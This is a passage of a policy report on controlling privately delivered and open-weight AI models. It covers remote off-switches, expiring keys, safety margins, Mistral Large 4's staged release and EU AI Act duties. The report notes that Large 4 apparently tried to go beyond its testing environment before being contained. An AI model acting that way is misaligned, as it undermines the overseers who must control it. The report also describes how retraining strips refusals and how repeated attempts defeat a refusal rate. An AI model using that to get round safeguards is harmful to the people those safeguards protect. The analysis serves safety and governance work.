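| Licence key for downloads | Little after the download | New versions only | No | Yes | Yes | Cohere private deployment |
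| Licence that expires on the server | Little | On the expiry date, if the check holds | No | Yes | Yes | Common in other software |
| Signed containers and updates | Nothing about use | New versions only | No | Yes | Yes | NVIDIA's design |
| Usage counts | Volume | No | No | Yes, but patterns may be sensitive | If someone carries the counts out | Mistral's quarterly reports |
| Encrypted weights, key at start-up | Software version | At the next restart | Yes, within limits | Yes | Only with a key service on site | NVIDIA confidential containers |
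| Encrypted weights with a heartbeat | Software version and connection | After 30 minutes in Google's product | Yes, within limits | Yes | No | Connected Gemini |
| Sealed offline server | Nothing | By collecting the machine | Yes, on the seller's account | Yes | Yes | Gemini from Cirrascale |
| Customer logs for inspection | Whatever the inspector reports | No | No | Depends on the inspector | Yes | Mistral may audit, but does not require prompt logs |
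| Dedicated instance | Depends on retention and encryption | Within minutes | Yes, the developer keeps them | Strongest if encrypted | No | Cohere Model Vault |

No option in the table lets the developer see the prompts while also keeping them private from the developer, and no method of remote withdrawal works on a server that stays offline. The most protective products mainly protect the developer's property and the customer's data. People outside the contract benefit if these products keep stolen weights out of circulation, but much less if an authorised customer causes the harm.

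### The dispute over remote off-switches

Many customers would object to a switch even if it worked perfectly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over Anthropic's bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government argued that Anthropic could control how the military used its technology (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). Anthropic denied this to a federal appeals court on 22 April 2026, saying it had no visibility into Claude, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic*). Newsday (2026) described the filing as an attempt to counter the supply chain label.

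Anthropic had an obvious reason to make that argument, and it described its own deployment rather than what is technically possible. Still, the case is awkward for developers because Anthropic used the lack of an off-switch to show that it was a safe supplier, while a safety researcher would count it as a weakness.

Customers worry about continuity because a lost connection could stop the model. Suppose a hospital's model stops after 30 minutes without a heartbeat, and the hospital has four two-hour internet outages a year. The model would be down for an hour and a half each time, or six hours a year, plus the time it takes to restart. Faults on the developer's side could have the same effect. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists an unavailable key service and missing or expired reference data among the causes of a failed start, and neither involves wrongdoing by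 the customer.

An off-switch also gives attackers a valuable target. If one developer's key service controlled 300 customers' models, an intruder who took it over might be able to stop them all at once. A government could also order the developer to stop them, as the export directive behind Claude Fable 5's withdrawal from Bedrock suggests.

Customers may also worry about what else a sealed program does on their network. Cohere addresses this concern for its encrypted vaults by publishing the code for the parts it writes and letting outsiders rebuild them to check that the fingerprints match. A developer could do the same for the software it delivers while keeping the weights secret. The customer could then see exactly when the program would stop and what it would send out.

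### Expiry, escrow and inspection

A longer interval between renewals would solve much of the continuity problem. If the hospital's model could run for seven days without contact, none of the two-hour outages would affect it. However, a customer whose approval the developer had withdrawn could disconnect the server and keep using the model for up to a week. For an air-gapped server, someone could carry in a new key every 90 days. If the developer decided to withdraw the model at a random point in that period, the old key would take 45 days on average to expire. That is too slow to stop an attack in progress, but much better than a copy that never expires.

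Even if both sides agree that the model's key will expire unless renewed, the developer could refuse to renew it in an argument over fees. An escrow agent, a third party that holds the keys under rules both sides have accepted, could prevent that. The rules might require the agent to renew the key during a payment dispute or if the developer went bankrupt, and let it refuse only after a finding of serious danger. A German ministry, for example, could insist on a German agent, which would make it harder for a foreign government to shut off the model. But the developer would lose the power to act alone in an emergency, and the agent would become another target for attackers.

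An independent inspector could help with misuse, which neither expiry nor escrow can detect. Intel already does part of this job for Cohere's encrypted vaults on Intel processors. Its service checks evidence about the software only and issues a token valid for a few minutes, so the customer doesn't have to rely on Cohere's assurances. In a private deployment, a person with the right security clearance could also read a sample of the customer's logs on site and tell the developer only whether the customer had followed the rules.

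A bank might accept such an inspector in exchange for a better model. The developer's bargaining power depends on how much better its model is than open-weight models, because a customer that refuses expiry dates and inspections can download one of those instead.

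## What has to be settled before the model is delivered?

If a customer accepts neither expiry dates nor inspections, the developer has to find most problems before it hands over the model. When the customer is a bank, for example, the developer has to work out in advance what the bank's staff might do with the model over several years. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to consider what anyone might do with the model over that time.

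### What the tests have to cover

Most developers test a model roughly as they would serve it, with its refusals intact, their own filters around it and the tools available at the time. Any of these conditions may change after delivery.

The customer may retrain the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that anyone can do this to an open-weight model. A private customer can too if the developer supplies fine-tuning tools or fails to lock the weights. Retraining can weaken refusals and make the model better at a task the developer never tested. The customer may also leave out the filters, so a test that includes them may not reflect the system the customer runs.

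Tools that don't exist yet are harder to plan for. A model that cannot break into a network today may be able to next year, with the same weights, once somebody writes better software for splitting a long job into steps and checking each one.

The developer also has to test the version it will deliver. Mistral Large 4 has three reasoning modes, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, and the highest is meant for difficult problems with many steps. A safety test run in the lowest mode could miss abilities that any user can switch on. Mistral also planned compressed versions that need fewer processors. Compression slightly changes the numbers in the model file, so the developer should check that the compressed model still refuses the requests the original refused.

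### How large should the safety margin be?

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be too dangerous to supply if it could complete 60% of the tasks in a test of attack skills. Its new model completes 40%. Before it relies on the 20-point gap, the developer has to allow for everything that could raise the score before it could withdraw the model. It should deliver only if

*S + m + e + g × t < T*

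where *S* is the measured score, *m* the points a skilled team could add by modifying the model, *e* the possible error in the test, *g* the monthly gain from better tools, *t* the number of months before the developer could notice the gain and withdraw the model, and *T* the threshold.

The developer can detect such a gain without seeing any customer's server, because it can repeat the test every month on its own copy of the same weights, using the newest tools. Withdrawing the model takes longer than detecting the gain.

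In this invented example, modification adds seven points, the test could be wrong by three, and better tools add one point a month.

| Arrangement | Points from modification | Months until withdrawal | Highest score to plan for | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0 | 1 | 44% | Yes |
| Private, with a key that expires every 90 days | 7 | 4 | 54% | Yes |
| Private, no expiry, used for three years | 7 | 36 | 86% | No |
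| Open weights | 7 | No limit | Passes 60% after ten months | No |

Whether a model passes depends on how quickly the developer can get it back. A developer could still sell copies without an expiry date, but only of a weaker model. To keep passing for three years in this example, the model would have to score below 14% on the day of delivery.

The real growth would probably not follow a straight line for three years, because fixed weights limit how much better tools can add. Defenders will have better tools too. A developer might also reasonably accept a smaller margin for one bank than for a public download, since far fewer people could misuse the bank's copy, though a thief or a dishonest administrator could still take it.

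Nobody has good estimates of *m* and *g*, and a developer that guessed them too high would keep useful models from honest customers. But a developer that sets no threshold cannot have a margin. Cohere's launch test has this problem because it compares a new model only with earlier ones. The difference between two versions can be very large. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that, according to Mistral, the company's new model succeeded in 59.9% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office work, while its predecessor succeeded in 6.3%. A check for regressions would count that change only as an improvement.

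### Mistral's three weeks of testing

Mistral released Large 4 in stages. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview on its API, where it monitored traffic and blocked malicious requests. It said it would publish the weights on 27 October. It also set up a second, private API. According to Journal du Net, leading security firms and state authorities would use this API to examine the model's cyber abilities more closely before the public release.

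These partners had the same model with limited moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. This was sensible because anyone who downloaded the weights would also be free of the API's filters. But partners who use a model through an API don't have the weights, so they could not retrain it as freely as someone who downloads them. Press coverage of the programme doesn't mention a version that Mistral deliberately retrained to do harm.

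The model was also still changing when the preview opened. Mistral told customers that its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, was "still in flight". It trained the model for three more weeks and credited this with better coding and defensive security work. The weights that people downloaded at the end of the month therefore differed from the ones partners had first tried. Mistral may have given partners newer versions, but they can't have had much time with the last one.

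Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned. CNA reported that tests with governments and companies had helped improve the model's performance, but that does not establish that the model was safe to publish. Mistral had announced the planned date on the first day of the preview, before its partners could have finished testing. It may have been ready to cancel the release, but the coverage mentions no test result that would have led it to do so. Mistral's documentation (Mistral, 2026) gives 5 November as the date of general availability.

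One incident became public during the preview. In CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had contained the attempts with software. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* adds that Mistral had expected this. Neither report describes what the model tried to reach, how often it tried or which barrier stopped it.

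Those details matter more to a private customer than to a hosted one, because the software that confined the model was part of Mistral's test environment and is not delivered with the weights. A bank that lets its own copy run programs has to build its own containment software, and would want to know what Mistral's had to withstand.

### What Mistral measured

The published results come partly from Mistral and partly from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the independent scores for the preview version.

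| Test | Result for Large 4 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA: reproduce a real flaw in open-source software, then repair it | 82% | Artificial Analysis |
| CWE-Bench-AA | 51% | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepsecBench-AA | 16% | Artificial Analysis |
| Cyber Index, which combines the three tests above | 50 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cybench: 40 challenges from security competitions | 93% solved | Mistral |
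| Timed security competition, 40 minutes | 18 of 19 tasks | Mistral |
| Refusal of malicious requests | 96.6% | Mistral |

Large 4 had the highest score of any listed model on the first test but did much worse on the other two. Its index score of 50 matched that of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese open-weight model, and was below the 56 of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is also free to download. Mistral scored the released version at 51 after the extra training.

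Two closed models in the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0% and 1% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, but Artificial Analysis marked both as having declined some tasks. Astra beat Large 4 on each of the other two tests, with 63% and 37%, averaging 50% against about 34% for Large 4. Astra's zero therefore reflects its refusals and doesn't show what it could do without them. Refusals are a useful safeguard on a hosted service, but a customer who can retrain a copy could remove them, so the developer needs to know how the model scores without them.

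Mistral called the 96.6% refusal rate the highest among open models, but reports also differ on what it covers. iXBT's article describes it as an average over three public tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, which contain many kinds of harmful request. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes it as the rate for requests about cyberattacks. If it is an average, the rate for cyberattack requests alone could be higher or lower.

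At a rate of 96.6%, 34 of every thousand requests still get through. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, a person who tried 20 different requests would have a 50% chance of getting at least one useful answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a question will often refuse the next. But someone running the model at home can try thousands of versions, and no provider can cut off their access. The rate also applies only to the model as Mistral trained it, not to a copy that someone has retrained to stop refusing.

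Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards for that reason, according to news.at. It continues to adjust them based on live monitoring. These changes help customers on its API but don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Press coverage of the release is almost entirely about cyber abilities and general refusals, and reports no test of whether Large 4 could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. A refusal rate alone would not answer that question. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral promised to give details of its safety tests, so a buyer worried about those harms should check the details for such a test and ask Mistral directly if it is missing.

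### The same model for defenders and attackers

Mistral argues that publishing the weights makes people safer. Defending software often begins with proving that a flaw is real, which means writing something close to an attack, and the filters of closed models can block this work. In the Computertrends account, Mistral also says that losing access to a model during an incident can itself be a security risk. In a press release quoted in Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*, it objects to depending on a supplier that could arbitrarily disable a customer's cyber defence.

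Recent events give the argument some support. The near-zero scores for Astra and Opus 5.5 show that closed models do refuse work that a defender might need. Bedrock customers also temporarily lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June. By October, according to Clubic, Google was offering Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cyber defence experts, and Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to verified organisations. A hospital outside those groups would have to use other tools to defend itself.

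Mistral's co-founder Guillaume Lample adds that attackers already get round the safeguards of closed models, which would mean that refusals mostly restrict honest users. He says in The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* that Large 4 will let companies and governments defend themselves against these attackers.

Attackers can download Large 4 too, as The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* points out. It cites Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at the security company Sophos, who says that advanced models need monitoring and controls whatever country they come from. An attacker with a downloaded copy also avoids the logging and account closures of a hosted service. Stock acknowledged to reporters that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". He also said he was not comfortable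 living in a world without open weights.

The hardware needed to run the model prevents some people from using it, but not the most dangerous ones. The examples in Mistral's model card all use eight graphics processors, far more than a home computer has, but a criminal group could rent them.

How much the release helps attackers depends on what they could already get. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The newsletter takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep strong offensive AI tools out of malicious hands. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was already public and had a higher cyber score than Large 4, so an attacker who had it would gain little from Large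 4, except perhaps on the kind of task where Large 4 did best.

But much of Mistral's case for defenders doesn't require publication. A power company that fears refusals and sudden withdrawal could buy a private copy with fewer refusals and no remote switch. It would then have both things Mistral says defenders need, and attackers would not receive the same file. Mistral already gives a specialised variant to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense. Publication still does more for defenders who cannot get a contract, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, though they would also need access to eight processors. Stock says he wants everyone to have these defences.

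### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the same decision in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. It assumed that a capable attacker would download the larger model, remove its refusals and retrain it to be as useful as possible for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's own researchers played that attacker in biology and cyber security before the release.

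The researchers measured the retrained model's capabilities rather than its behavior, using OpenAI's tests for severe biological and cyber risk. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework, and with open-weight models that anyone could already download.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was also below the High level. OpenAI then compared it with the open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available to the public but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

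This is a much better test for an irreversible release than a refusal rate, because it measures how bad the result would be once the safeguards fail. The attacker in the test also had OpenAI's staff, computing power and training software, which few real attackers could match in 2025.

However, real attackers have more time than OpenAI's testers had. OpenAI tested the model with the tools of August 2025, and people can use the same weights with any tool released later. OpenAI also chose the two fields, designed the retraining and decided where the High level begins, although it had outside experts review the method. Another developer with weaker researchers could run a similar test, fail to make its model dangerous and wrongly conclude that nobody could.

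The comparison with other open models is reasonable for a single release, because a model that gives attackers nothing new can do little extra harm, but it doesn't limit gradual increases over many releases. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best public model, the capabilities available to attackers keep growing even though no single developer adds much. A developer should therefore pass both of OpenAI's comparisons, one with the models already available and one with a fixed level of danger.

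### What a seller of private models could copy

A company that sells closed models to known customers can use OpenAI's worst-case test almost unchanged. The likely attackers are a dishonest administrator, a thief or the customer itself, rather than anyone with an internet connection, but each of them could retrain a copy that the developer had not locked. A seller that ships fine-tuning tools should at least test what a customer could produce with them.

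If the seller uses an attested lock that refuses to run retrained versions, it could test the locked product and plan for a smaller gain from modification. The seller should still run the full test once, because the lock can fail, and stolen weights could then be modified as freely as published ones.

If a closed model is no more capable than an open-weight model the customer could download for free, neither private delivery nor theft would add much danger. A developer can't use this argument for a much stronger model, because the harm from losing a copy depends on how far the model is ahead of the public ones. The models that are furthest ahead are also the ones customers will pay most for.

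Private sellers can also release in smaller steps than Mistral could. Suppose a developer has 300 customers. It might run a new model on its own platform for two months, deliver it to ten customers with network connections, and then wait another two months before supplying the rest, with the air-gapped customers last. If researchers found a fault in the third month, only those ten customers would have copies, and the developer could ask them all to update. Mistral could stage its release only up to the first download, because whoever downloaded the file first could pass it to everyone else.

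Customers with air-gapped systems would complain that they were always four months behind. The developer could answer that faults take longest to repair on their systems. The developer might lose some sales in a fast-moving market, but the delay would matter little to a ministry that takes a year to approve new software.

Developers can also give different customers different models. A security firm may need a model that can reproduce attacks, but the bank's internal assistant doesn't need that ability. If the developer trained the bank's model without it, an employee who got past the model's refusals would get poor help with a password stealer. This would work better than a filter, which the bank could switch off, but a separate model for each kind of customer is expensive to train and test. A developer that publishes weights has to choose one version for everyone, or publish several and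 accept that attackers will use the most capable one.

### Evidence to ask for

A customer, an insurer or an outside reviewer could ask a developer for the following before it delivers a model that it cannot take back:

- **The version tested.** The results should be for the exact weights in the delivery, including any compressed copy, in the strongest reasoning mode.
- **Scores without safeguards.** The developer should report what the model can do in biology, chemistry and cyber security when the filters are off and the refusals are gone.
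- **A serious attempt at misuse.** A skilled team should have retrained the model to do harm, or the developer should show why its lock would prevent this. The report should state how much time and computing power the team had.
- **The limit and the margin.** The developer should have written down before the tests which result would stop delivery, and should state how far below it the model came.
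- **Incidents during testing.** If the model tried to leave its test environment, the customer needs to know what it did and which barriers held.
- **The date of the next test.** The developer should repeat the tests on its own copy as tools improve, and tell customers the result.
- **The route for a correction.** For each form of deployment, the developer should state how a fix would reach the customer and how long that would take.

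Mistral's published results for Large 4 would meet only some of these requirements. They include good independent evidence of cyber ability, but it comes from testing the preview rather than the final weights. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes closer, though a test from August 2025 would need repeating by now.

Developers may not want to publish all of this. A detailed account of how a team retrained a model to do harm would help others do the same, and a list of failed barriers would help attackers. A developer that sells its model privately can show the full report to a customer's security staff under a confidentiality agreement and publish a summary. A developer that releases open weights has no limited group of customers to show it to, so an outside reviewer would have to read the full version on the public's behalf.

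A large bank could make the evidence a condition of purchase, but a company of 20 people could not, and it would have nobody able to judge a test of the model's biological abilities. The developer could help by preparing one report for each version and giving it to every customer, since they all receive the same weights.

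## What do EU and US rules require of a developer that cannot monitor use?

A regulator can make a developer hand over its test results before delivery, which a company of 20 people cannot do. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systemic-risk models, and California and New York have narrower laws for the largest developers.

### Provider, modifier and deployer

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. According to the European Commission, the provider need not be based in the EU or charge for the model. The legal definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and the Act's recitals mention downloads and physical copies as well as APIs. Mistral is therefore a provider whether it offers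 a French bank an API, delivers a model to the bank's server or publishes the weights.

Article 53 requires every provider to document its model and inform the companies that build on it. It also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data (European Commission, 2025). Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft.

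The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If it builds its assistant from a delivered model, it is also the assistant's provider. Most deployer duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. For those uses, a deployer must have people oversee the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. An assistant that answers staff questions is not normally high-risk, so the Act would not require the bank to keep the logs that could reveal an employee's request for malware.

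A customer that retrains a model can become the provider of the new version. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission says this happens only if the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a change when retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the customer doesn't know the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. A bank with one server of eight processors like those used to train Mistral Large 4 would need about 15 years to reach that threshold.

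Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute. A customer that removes them would usually still be legally a deployer, and the developer would keep the provider's duties for a model it can no longer inspect. The compute test is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that a small change had greatly increased the systemic risk.

### What the Code accepts instead of logs

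The Act leaves the details of monitoring to a voluntary code, which providers can follow to show that they comply. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the measures for systemic-risk models. The Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Signatories promise "appropriate" post-market monitoring, and the Code lists eleven examples. Only two clearly require access to the model's traffic: privacy-preserving logging, and monitoring hidden reasoning in models whose weights are not public. A developer can do most of the others without hosting the model. It can collect user feedback, open an anonymous reporting channel, pay people who find faults, gather reports of customers who broke its usage restrictions, and watch "known malware, public forums, and/or social media" for patterns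 of use. Signatories must consider the examples but need not use them all, so a developer that sells only air-gapped models could probably comply without seeing a prompt.

These sources mostly reveal misuse only after its effects have spread outside the customer's organization. If the bank employee's password stealer turned up in a public malware collection, the developer could study it, but could rarely tell from the code which model had written it. A report from a colleague at the bank would be far more useful, provided the colleague knew where to send it.

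A signatory that runs its own hosted service must also monitor the model there. That monitoring also helps private customers who run the same weights. But people who expect monitoring have a reason to avoid the hosted service, so its traffic is not a representative sample of misuse.

Outside testers can provide some of the information missing from the logs. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. The evaluators' findings about a model's abilities apply equally to a private copy, since it has the same weights.

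The Code's glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the developer retires the model "from being made available on the market". On a literal reading, the duty to monitor would end when the developer stops selling a version, even though a bank may keep using an air-gapped copy for years. It would also end if Mistral withdrew an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

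### Reporting serious incidents

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Incident involving the model | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

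Each deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that hosts the model might match an attack to its logs within days, but one that delivered the model to an air-gapped server might never find out, in which case it would never have to report.

To learn of incidents, signatories must consider the same methods as for monitoring, review sources such as police and media reports, and tell customers and users where to report. Mistral's terms give customers 48 hours to report a serious incident involving a systemic-risk model. If a power company took all 48 hours and Mistral then took its two days to report to the AI Office, the office could learn of a blackout four days after the power company knew the model was involved.

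Under the Code, a signatory can direct third parties to report either to it or to the authorities, so Mistral's clause against customers reporting directly to the authorities does not clearly conflict with the Code.

The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events. The signatory must later add an analysis of the cause, including the prompts involved and any safeguards that failed. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory updates the report at least every four weeks, and it submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In a private deployment, the prompts are on the customer's server, if the customer recorded them. A signatory that lacks some of the information can say so in its report.

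Samwald and colleagues recognise that the evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer hears of an incident, and conclude that signatories need processes in place beforehand to preserve it. The obvious way to do this for a private deployment is to require the customer by contract to keep logs, but the Code doesn't specifically ask for this. Mistral's right to request information from customers won't help if they didn't keep it.

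### Delivered copies and published weights

The Code distinguishes private delivery from publication most clearly in its rules on theft. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish them for download or securely delete them. A developer that delivers a closed model to a bank has done neither, so its duty to protect the weights appears to continue.

The detailed measures include a register of every place that stores the weights, encryption in transit and, where appropriate, attested hardware. They apply to "unreleased" weights. The Seoul commitments use the same ambiguous word, but here the rule on when protection ends suggests that a private copy still counts as unreleased. The developer would have to write many of these measures into its contract, since it cannot decide who enters the bank's data centre.

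A model is exempt from the security measures if a more capable one is already free to download. For example, if a closed Cohere model fell into the systemic-risk category but was less capable than Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Cohere would not have to apply these measures.

The Code does not exempt open-weight models from its rules on misuse. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit how they release the model and that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. Examples include holding back the weights at first, as Mistral did for three weeks with Large 4, and giving others safety tools, as IBM and Mistral do with their guard models. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards being switched off. A developer could therefore hardly justify delivering a dangerous model by pointing to a filter the customer can remove.

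The EU AI Act exempts providers of freely licensed models from some ordinary documentation duties. News.at notes that the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Large 4 might not qualify anyway, because its licence restricts offering it as a service.

### What a recall could achieve

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider does not comply with a request, another article lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

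Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do so. The developer's own copy is enough for this evaluation, so the Commission can gather its evidence without customers' involvement, even if they all run the model offline.

A recall is more difficult. The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it, but it doesn't define the recall of a model. If the same meaning applies, a developer might comply by making a serious attempt at a recall, even if some customers ignored it.

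Suppose the Commission asks a developer to recall a closed model that it has delivered to 300 customers. Of these, 200 run the model on servers that stop unless the developer sends a regular signal, and the other 100 have ordinary copies. The developer could stop the 200 within the hour. It would have to write to the rest, end their licences and ask them to certify that they had deleted the model. If 95 complied, five copies would remain in use, and the developer could give the authorities the names of the five companies that refused. Article 93 applies to the provider, but national authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk and could pursue those companies themselves.

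For an open-weight model, Mistral could close its API, stop offering support and ask hosting companies to remove the files. That would reduce casual use, and many businesses would probably stop using a model that the Commission considered dangerous. But Mistral could not trace the people who already hold a copy, many of whom live outside the EU. A criminal group that had downloaded Large 4 could keep running it without the API or support.

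The Commission's powers would have been most useful during the preview of Large 4, from 6 to 29 October, when Mistral could still have withdrawn the model from everyone by closing its APIs. The preview lasted 17 working days, but Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk, so an evaluation that began with the preview might not have finished in time. The Commission could start earlier if the provider told it about the model during training.

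### Is Mistral Large 4 a systemic-risk model?

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Mistral's documents don't establish whether Large 4 exceeded that threshold, but an outsider can estimate its training compute in two ways.

The first starts from the size of the model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (two to process the token and four to adjust the parameters), which gives

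*C = 6 × N × D*

where *C* is the number of training operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. According to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, 49 billion are active. The model would then cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. News.at gives 52 billion active parameters, which lowers the figure to about 32 trillion.

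Mistral doesn't publish the number of tokens. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it doesn't communicate about its training datasets.

The second method uses the hardware. The Tribune reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, while Journal du Net gives a round 4,000. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, drawing on a CNBC report, puts the training time at two months. Each processor can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large training runs use only part of that capacity, and 35% is a reasonable assumption.

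| Assumptions | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|
| 3,800 processors, 60 days, 35% use | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 4,000 processors, 60 days, 35% use | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 3,800 processors, 60 days, 20% use | 0.98 × 10^25 |
| 3,800 processors, 81 days, 35% use | 2.3 × 10^25 |

These are estimates, and Mistral has not confirmed how much of its processors' capacity it used. On the first set of assumptions, the model would have crossed the threshold after about 35 days. To stay below it for the full two months, Mistral would have had to use about 20% of that capacity or less. That is possible, because reinforcement learning often leaves processors idle while the model generates its attempts. The last row adds the three weeks of training after the preview, assuming that Mistral kept the whole cluster working on Large 4. Lower-precision arithmetic could also raise the total, because it makes the processors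 work faster.

Training Mistral's Large 4 probably took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. If so, Mistral had to notify the European Commission. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a provider should estimate the compute before a large training run begins, and may have to notify the Commission before the run is complete.

Mistral could still contest the classification. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* describes two arguments: that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that it has them but presents no systemic risk. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware's comparison supports the first argument, because the preview scored 38 on a general index, behind at least five Chinese open models. The Commission could reply that Large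 4 scored highest of the listed models on one of the cyber tests. If the Commission rejected Mistral's case, the full duties would continue to apply.

People who drafted the Code might sympathize somewhat with Mistral. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They also doubted whether the compute threshold would remain suitable as more models crossed it.

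The older Mistral Large 2 may have passed the 10^25 threshold before Large 4 did, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in an undated LexisNexis summary. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral's promises under the Code are much more demanding than anything it has published. It would need a safety framework at least two weeks before the preview and a report on the model by the time the preview opened. It would also have to finish a new risk assessment before releasing any version it had deliberately and materially changed, which probably includes the weights it published on 29 October. The AI Office receives these documents in full, but signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so Mistral may have a framework that it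 has not published.

### What the three companies signed

Cohere, IBM and Mistral have all signed the Code. Cohere (2026) confirmed its signature in July, and IBM and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories.

The general-purpose Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which covers monitoring, incidents and recall, applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A company without such a model has no obligations under that chapter, even if it signs the whole Code.

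IBM is probably in that position. A Granite model with 8 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, far more than developers normally use. Cohere's position is less clear. Command A, its flagship model of early 2025, has 111 billion parameters and would cross the threshold at about 15 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model, though Cohere may have used fewer. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

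Below this threshold, Cohere has to document its models but has no duty under Article 55 to look for misuse or report incidents. If a model crossed it, Cohere could no longer leave monitoring entirely to its private customers, as its framework does, and would need to gather evidence in some of the other ways set out in the Code.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements, including publishing a safety framework, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York amended its RAISE Act to use similar thresholds, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

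| Company | A model above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Very unlikely | Not in 2025 |
| IBM | Very unlikely for Granite | Yes, more than $60 billion a year |
| Mistral | No, on the estimate for Large 4 | Probably not yet |

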